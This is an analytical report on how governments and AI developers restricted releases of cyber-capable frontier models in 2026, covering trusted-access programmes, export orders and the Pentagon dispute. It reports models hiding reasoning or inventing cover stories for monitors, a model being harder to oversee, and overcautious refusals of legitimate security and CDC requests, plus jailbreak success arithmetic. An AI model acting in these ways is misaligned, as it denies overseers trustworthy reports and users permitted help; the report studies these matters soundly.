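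The case against Anthropic may also depend on whether its models' break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU, which the Commission has asked about. If they didn't, the official's argument about effects on the EU market would be hard to apply.

### What each kind of access has produced

| | AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Developers' consent, since 2023 | Legal powers, since 2 August 2026 |
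| Closed models it can test | Any that a developer shares, including unreleased ones | Mainly those on the EU market |
| If a developer refuses | AISI has no remedy | A fine, or limits on selling the model |
| Public results by early December 2026 | Scores, methods and known faults for many models | Requests for information; apparently no evaluations or fines |

Voluntary access has so far produced much more evidence than legal powers, including the strongest public result on complete cyberattacks. This is partly because AISI had a three-year start. But a good test also often needs a special version of the model and help from the developer's engineers, and a company can comply with a legal demand while giving much less help.

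The main weakness of relying on developers' consent is that a third party can persuade them to withdraw it, as the September dispute shows. A British law requiring tests before release might have forced the companies to delay their British launches or negotiate with both governments. It would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The EU would have had much the same problem, because its powers are also tied to its market.

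When the companies' voluntary documents fell short, the Commission could use its powers to demand more, whereas AISI would have had to ask again. It is not yet known whether the replies reveal anything new about the models.

The two approaches could work together. The AI Office can demand a model but has limited staff to test it, while AISI has the staff but can't demand models. Since the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, it might find Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise useful. AISI would have to consider whether American developers would still share unreleased models with a tester that also worked for their regulator.

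## How companies decide to restrict a release

Neither AISI nor the European Commission appears to have stopped a frontier model from reaching the public. When tests show that a model is dangerous, its developer usually decides who gets it. Besides releasing the model in full or abandoning it, a developer can:

- delay the release while it improves the safeguards
- give the model only to partners it has vetted
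- release the model to everyone with its hacking abilities blocked
- lift that block for security specialists who prove their identity
- keep the model for its own staff

Developers tend to combine several options because each has a different weakness. Delaying a release also holds up defenders, vetting depends on choosing trustworthy partners, and blocking depends on recognising dangerous requests.

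Trusted access means giving a model, or its riskier abilities, only to vetted users. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI TAC Program Expands Defender Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI expanded the programme in April 2026 and offers several tiers of access to people whose identity it has verified. Identity checks make misuse easier to trace and banned users less likely to return, but they can't show what someone intends to do.

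The best-documented restrictions all concern cyber capabilities. No developer appears to have publicly restricted a model because it was too good at military planning or intelligence analysis.

### Claude Mythos Preview

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company therefore reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, a step it had never taken before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

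Anthropic then found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without human help. It also compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Willison (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway to another 29.

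*Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a standard benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks, so Cybench could no longer measure how far the model had advanced. The model scored 0.83 out of 1 on CyberGym, another standard benchmark, which uses known flaws in real software.

Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's evidence. The company said it had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was that old. AISI's tests on simulated networks also supported the claim that the model was a large advance.

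On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It thought the model could speed up attacks as well as repairs, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model first.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. MeriTalk lists 11 main partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

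Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is an average of about 200 for each of the roughly 50 initial partners. The announcement doesn't give the number they had fixed, and it describes checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck.

If each flaw took one working day to check and fix, 10,000 would take one engineer about 40 years. Split among 50 large organisations, the work would take each less than a year of one engineer's time. It would be much harder for open-source projects that rely on a few maintainers. Even before Glasswing began, Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on security reports written with AI.

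On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. The 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

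In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Yet less than two weeks later, it released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing.

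Anthropic was probably able to release Fable 5 so soon because blocking most cyber work is easier than separating attack from defence. It had described the main difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards could be strong without being very precise, but this meant refusing many legitimate security requests.

### Whether Anthropic's policy required the decision

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks it does cover remained low, so the policy alone would probably have allowed a general release.

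Some readers took the footnote as evidence that the policy had failed. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one participant replied that the model might pose a specific danger the policy wasn't designed to address. Both views have some merit, because a policy can work as written and still have a serious gap if it doesn't cover the danger that leads a company to withhold its best model.

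The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its assessment of risk. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to meet this requirement. Even if the criticism is right, it concerns what Anthropic had to publish, not whether it could release the model.

Relying on a separate judgement let Anthropic act on a danger that its rules didn't cover, but it left outsiders without a published standard for when the restriction should end. The company's policy had no rules on cyber, so none would have prevented it from releasing the model a month later.

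### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework did have a relevant threshold. On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold for a Critical rating. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, which it now judged good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

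OpenAI had been preparing for a Critical rating since early August, which makes the two days less alarming. But outsiders had almost no time to examine the company's reasoning before the release, because OpenAI published its detailed safety evidence in the system card on the same day as the model.

At launch, Astra could help ordinary users with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked more advanced work such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access for advanced cyber work first, and OpenAI planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

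OpenAI restricted only Astra's riskiest abilities, whereas Anthropic had restricted all of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's approach let far more people use the model for ordinary work. But it also let anyone with an account try to get past the safeguards, while an outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to gain access to it. Anthropic accepted much the same risk when it released Fable 5.

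OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow, pause or stop harmless work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a monitor paused a task in ChatGPT, the user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface would stop.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate of 8.5% was about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

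The system card describes fixed tests of this kind, using prompts that other AI models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. If the cyber figures come from these tests, the comparison partly favours Astra, because the prompts targeted its predecessors. A new attacker that developed prompts against Astra itself might succeed more often. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so familiarity with the test is unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement.

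The remaining 8.5% matters more when someone can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (refusal rate)ⁿ

| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra gives disallowed help at least once | GPT-5.6 Sol gives disallowed help at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 83% | Over 99.9% |

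On these assumptions, someone would need eight attempts to have better than even odds of succeeding against Astra. The higher refusal rate slows misuse, but it would not by itself stop a patient attacker.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower. If Astra always complied with the same 8.5% of prompts and always refused the rest, repeating a refused prompt would never work. An attacker who learned from each refusal could succeed more often than the table shows. OpenAI also tests models against attackers that adapt during a conversation, and counts a model as successful only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this stricter test.

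The system card's jailbreak tests also leave out the filters and account monitoring in the released product. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter caught 90% of the disallowed answers Astra gave. Only 0.85% of attempts would then succeed, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall from 59% to about 8%. But a real filter might miss the same cleverly worded requests that Astra does.

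Repeated attempts also leave a record of suspicious requests. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so an attacker's chances of success may fall as these requests accumulate. A single successful attempt also rarely provides all the help needed for an attack, but a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, could. OpenAI therefore searches for such jailbreaks and has staff ready to respond to new ones at any hour.

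This evidence suggests that casual misuse became much harder. It does not show that the safeguards would stop a skilled and well-funded group, and AISI has found a way past the safeguards in every system it has tested. Whether reducing casual misuse was enough to justify the release depends on how much weight one gives to the few attackers who would persist.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra taking harmful actions that no user had requested. Astra seemed better behaved than Sol, receiving roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks inside the company. However, OpenAI found that Astra was harder to check because it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read.

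### Google and Gemini 4

Google began with smaller models built for cyber defence. In July 2026 it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that Google had not published its criteria for choosing these users.

On 2 September Google launched a wider trusted access programme called Fairwind. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes three priority groups: governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others depend on. Partners must limit access to their internal security teams and use protections such as multi-factor authentication. Google already had more than 650 partners, about three times as many as Glasswing had in June. But Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that only some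 of these partners get its specialised cyber models, so the two totals aren't quite comparable.

Google then used the programme for its new general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, which was announced on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the first users were a select group of defenders in Fairwind. According to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), they got the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Paying users of Google's developer interface and AI Ultra subscribers were due to get access next, but *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports no confirmed date for a general launch.

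Google's approach falls between those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public with no plan to release it, while Google intended from the start to release Argon more widely. OpenAI released a restricted version of Astra to the public while only its testers had access for advanced cyber work. Google gave defenders the unrestricted model before the public got any version. This gives defenders a head start, though its value depends on how long it lasts.

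Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists Fairwind among the model's safety measures, alongside training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. Google also has a commercial interest in Fairwind, because the programme serves Google Cloud customers as well as governments.

### Objections to restricted releases

Critics suspect that companies restrict models partly for commercial reasons. Willison acknowledges that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. Restriction may also suit a company that can't afford to serve a model widely. UC Today's *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes Mythos as very expensive to run and reports that Anthropic was trying to make it much more efficient before any general release.

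Willison still thinks Anthropic's caution was justified, because respected software maintainers had independently noticed a sudden improvement in AI-assisted security reports. AISI's tests and the repaired flaws are also evidence that the danger was real, but they can't show that Anthropic acted only because of it. A company could restrict a model in April for good safety reasons and keep it restricted in July for mainly financial ones, and outsiders would have trouble telling when the reasons changed.

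A second objection is that private companies are deciding who gets protected. Just Security points out that the initial Glasswing partners were mostly American and that European allies felt sidelined. It also warns that schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford strong defences may have to move to services run by the few large companies with early access, which would give those companies even more control.

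Anthropic's best defence is that it chose organisations whose software many others use. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a school without access to the model still benefits, provided it installs the update. This doesn't help with old equipment that no longer receives updates. The June expansion to over 15 countries addressed part of the complaint about allies. Google offers another partial answer by letting any Google Cloud customer use its code-repair tool, CodeMender, with publicly available models.

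A company could also publish its criteria and let rejected organisations appeal. This would make favouritism easier to detect, though the company would keep its power. Companies no longer make all these choices alone, because the White House has become involved in deciding who receives new models.

The third objection is that the head start is too short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by no more than that. Just Security also reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

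Expanding a programme helps more defenders but creates more places where access can leak. If, for illustration, each partner had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A leaked account is less serious than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can shut the account down.

Supporters can argue that restricting a release for even a few months gives defenders time to find and fix many flaws in widely used software, though this does little for organisations that are slow to install updates.

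### Models that stay inside the company

The debate is now moving to models that may never be released. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

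Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but it is weak evidence about any particular model. The sources are anonymous, and the report includes no test scores that would let outsiders compare the internal models with Astra or Mythos 5. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a journalist.

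Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from using it as customers, but the model can still cause harm itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

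OpenAI's precautions for Astra show what safer internal use might involve. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model and monitored all work in which the model used tools, alerting staff who could stop a task. It also required the model to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. These controls may work less well on stronger models. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

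Internal use also gives the developer a large advantage over others. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A company that keeps such a model to itself can use it to improve products and train later models, while outside researchers can't study its faults.

Companies could share some of the benefits of an internal model by using it in products for science, mathematics or business, without giving customers direct access to it. This would resemble the blocked general release of Fable 5, but with much narrower access. It would reduce opportunities for misuse, though the developer would still have to control the underlying model.

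Some outside checks, such as the US government's early access, depend on a planned release. If companies keep their most dangerous models internal, these checks may cover only the weaker ones.

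## When governments restrict or demand access

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two new models because officials feared that foreign users could get past the safeguards. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had cut ties with the company for insisting on limits to how the military could use Claude.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The less restricted Claude Mythos 5 was for vetted partners.

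At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times (2026).

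Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone. It announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities.

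On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He made no change for Fable 5. Restoring the less restricted model first makes sense if officials were worried about strangers getting past Fable 5's safeguards, because Mythos 5 depended more on choosing trustworthy users.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to a select group of US organisations that the federal government had approved, according to Newsday, so officials still had a say in who could use it after the requirement ended.

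### The technical evidence

Lutnick did not explain the technical basis for his order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and said the officials had described it only verbally. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and concluded that models such as GPT-5.5 could match the abilities shown in it.

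This argument about uplift is convincing for the flaws in the demonstration. But a jailbreak that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones that GPT-5.5 can't find, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule this out.

Anthropic also said that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But AISI may have been close. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 9 June the head of AISI's red team announced "substantial progress" towards one. AISI had got past the safeguards for single questions within hours, and after two more days it had sometimes got past them for longer tasks.

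AISI has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, so defeating Fable 5's safeguards doesn't show that they were unusually weak. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. The best reply is that the same jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model. Fable 5's safeguards were restricting access to abilities that Anthropic itself had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release.

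It is unclear how much testing the government did before it acted. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a finding by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, had alarmed the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concerns to NSA reviewers as well as Amazon executives. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of Fable 5.

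Officials may also have changed their minds within days. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved the launch (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). This claim comes from one anonymous source, who presumably sympathises with the company.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the industry believed there was "any factual basis" for the order. Objections from so many experts are hard to dismiss, but the experts would not have known if the NSA had secretly found something more serious.

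Just as little is publicly known about what led to the withdrawal. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials almost every day, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that it was unclear what Anthropic had been required to do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company strengthened its safeguards, the government found the jailbreak less serious than it had feared, or criticism had made the order too difficult to maintain.

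On 18 June 2026, a bipartisan group of four House members wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations and the names of the people or bodies that had prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what would have to happen before the government lifted the order.

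### Two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic.

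The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The second is a regulation about diversion, which is when a product ends up with someone other than its intended user. The department can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks reports of the models' hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, and the department had never before used it to require a licence for every foreigner. The rule cut off people outside the countries of concern, including a Canadian lawyer who used Fable 5 to draft contracts.

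### Why remote access was a new target

Export controls normally apply when someone transfers a thing or the knowledge needed to make it, such as a machine, a copy of a program or a technical drawing. Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign engineer in California can also count, as a "deemed export". But a person who uses Claude receives neither the model nor its source code, because the model runs on a server that receives the prompt and sends back an answer.

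The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on those opinions. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, extended controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but not to models offered as a service. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the department regulate remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have this authority.

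Controlling remote access is easier to defend as policy, because a foreign intelligence service doesn't need its own copy of Mythos 5 if it can use the model through an ordinary account. Mayer Brown suggests that the government may have wanted to control only what the models could produce, such as working exploits, without claiming authority over AI models in general. But Lutnick's order covered all access by foreign nationals, including for work unrelated to hacking.

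### The lawsuit and the missing review

On 23 June an American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC (The Next Web, 2026). The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

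There is no public sign of a ruling. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide. It therefore remains unsettled whether remote access to a model counts as an export, and the department could make the same claim again.

Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. His answer is reasonable for the diversion ground but less convincing for the emerging-technology ground, because the House members cited a provision of the 2018 act that requires an interagency process and public notice before the Commerce Department identifies a technology for control.

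A review would have taken time, but it might have caught practical problems. For example, someone from the Defense Department could have pointed out that an order limited to foreigners would also take the models away from American defenders.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without a legal order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, which it did not name. OpenAI said that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and that they had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. The government approved the customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

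OpenAI had judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI also cited uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for releasing Sol in phases, so it might have chosen some kind of staged release anyway.

CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The government approved a general launch in early July. Public evidence doesn't show whether CAISI found anything that justified the delay.

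OpenAI accepted the request but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and defenders. OpenAI had a commercial interest in selling the model, but its point about defenders is a good one, since about 200 organisations were in Project Glasswing by then, ten times as many as could use Sol.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were choosing customers with "No law. No process. No oversight" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Sol's delay lasted only about two weeks and OpenAI had agreed to it, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two models overnight. Kessler later said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order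 14409, which describes participation as voluntary.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

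The limits on the military's use of Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's training and testing had shown Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law did not anticipate.

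Amodei's argument about weapons was an assessment for adoption, in which a developer told a buyer that its product was not good enough for a particular job. Normally the buyer can disagree, run its own tests and accept the risk. But better test scores would not have answered the argument about surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

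Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same day, the official who had written the case against it wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a possible contract.

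### How the courts divided

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the Pentagon designated it under both a defence procurement law and a wider law on the security of federal supply chains. The designations led to separate cases. A district court in San Francisco heard the procurement case, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and applied a law aimed at saboteurs too broadly. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

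Lin particularly criticized the evidence. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Its author warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

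The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that models with too many constraints might shut down and cause operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

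Training alone can make a model refuse a task, so this worry doesn't depend on a secret switch. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and in the MA-Bench tests of mission analysis, a content filter cut off several of Fable 5.1's briefs. But both cases involved commercial models, while the Pentagon uses special versions. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, which should reveal many unwanted refusals. Lin noted that the government had not explained why this testing would be inadequate.

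Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeal, makes the strongest argument for its side. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The Pentagon said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which a commander could reasonably find unacceptable. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 addresses the same concern by requiring contract terms that stop vendors from disabling or altering the government's AI systems.

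This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), a government lawyer says the Pentagon had to act too quickly to use a milder measure. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. It may have needed that long to find a replacement during a war, but it was evidently willing to rely on Claude in the meantime.

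The appeals ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed smaller panels that had sided with the government.

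### Comparing the three cases

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | No access for foreigners without a licence | Release only to approved customers at first | Claude for all lawful uses |
| Evidence | A reported jailbreak; no published evaluation | A CAISI evaluation, apparently unpublished | A four-page memo, which came out in court |
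| Legal authority | Export control law, used in a new way | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | Two supply-chain laws |
| Challenge | A customer sued; no known ruling | No order to challenge | One win and one loss for Anthropic; rehearing request pending |
| Speed | Took effect the same day; lasted 18 days | Lasted about two weeks | Took effect within days; still in force after nine months |

The government's technical case for restrictions was strongest with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because nobody disputed that the underlying model was very good at hacking. The disagreement was about how much of that ability a jailbreak could unlock. In the Pentagon dispute, the model's abilities were hardly an issue, and Hegseth had even praised them as "exquisite".

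The public nevertheless knows much more about the government's reasoning in the Pentagon case, because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its records. Neither of the other restrictions lasted long enough for a court to force disclosure. OpenAI's agreement made disclosure even less likely, because there was no formal decision to contest.

Courts are also slow compared with these restrictions. The appeals court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even on an expedited schedule. The San Francisco court granted temporary relief in 17 days, but the whole export order lasted only slightly longer. A government can therefore avoid review, intentionally or not, by withdrawing a restriction quickly.

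Governments may need to act before a full evaluation is finished. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting would have left Fable 5 open to attackers for weeks. But the government could have suspended the models on 12 June and then shared its evidence with Anthropic in a written technical explanation within a few days. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.
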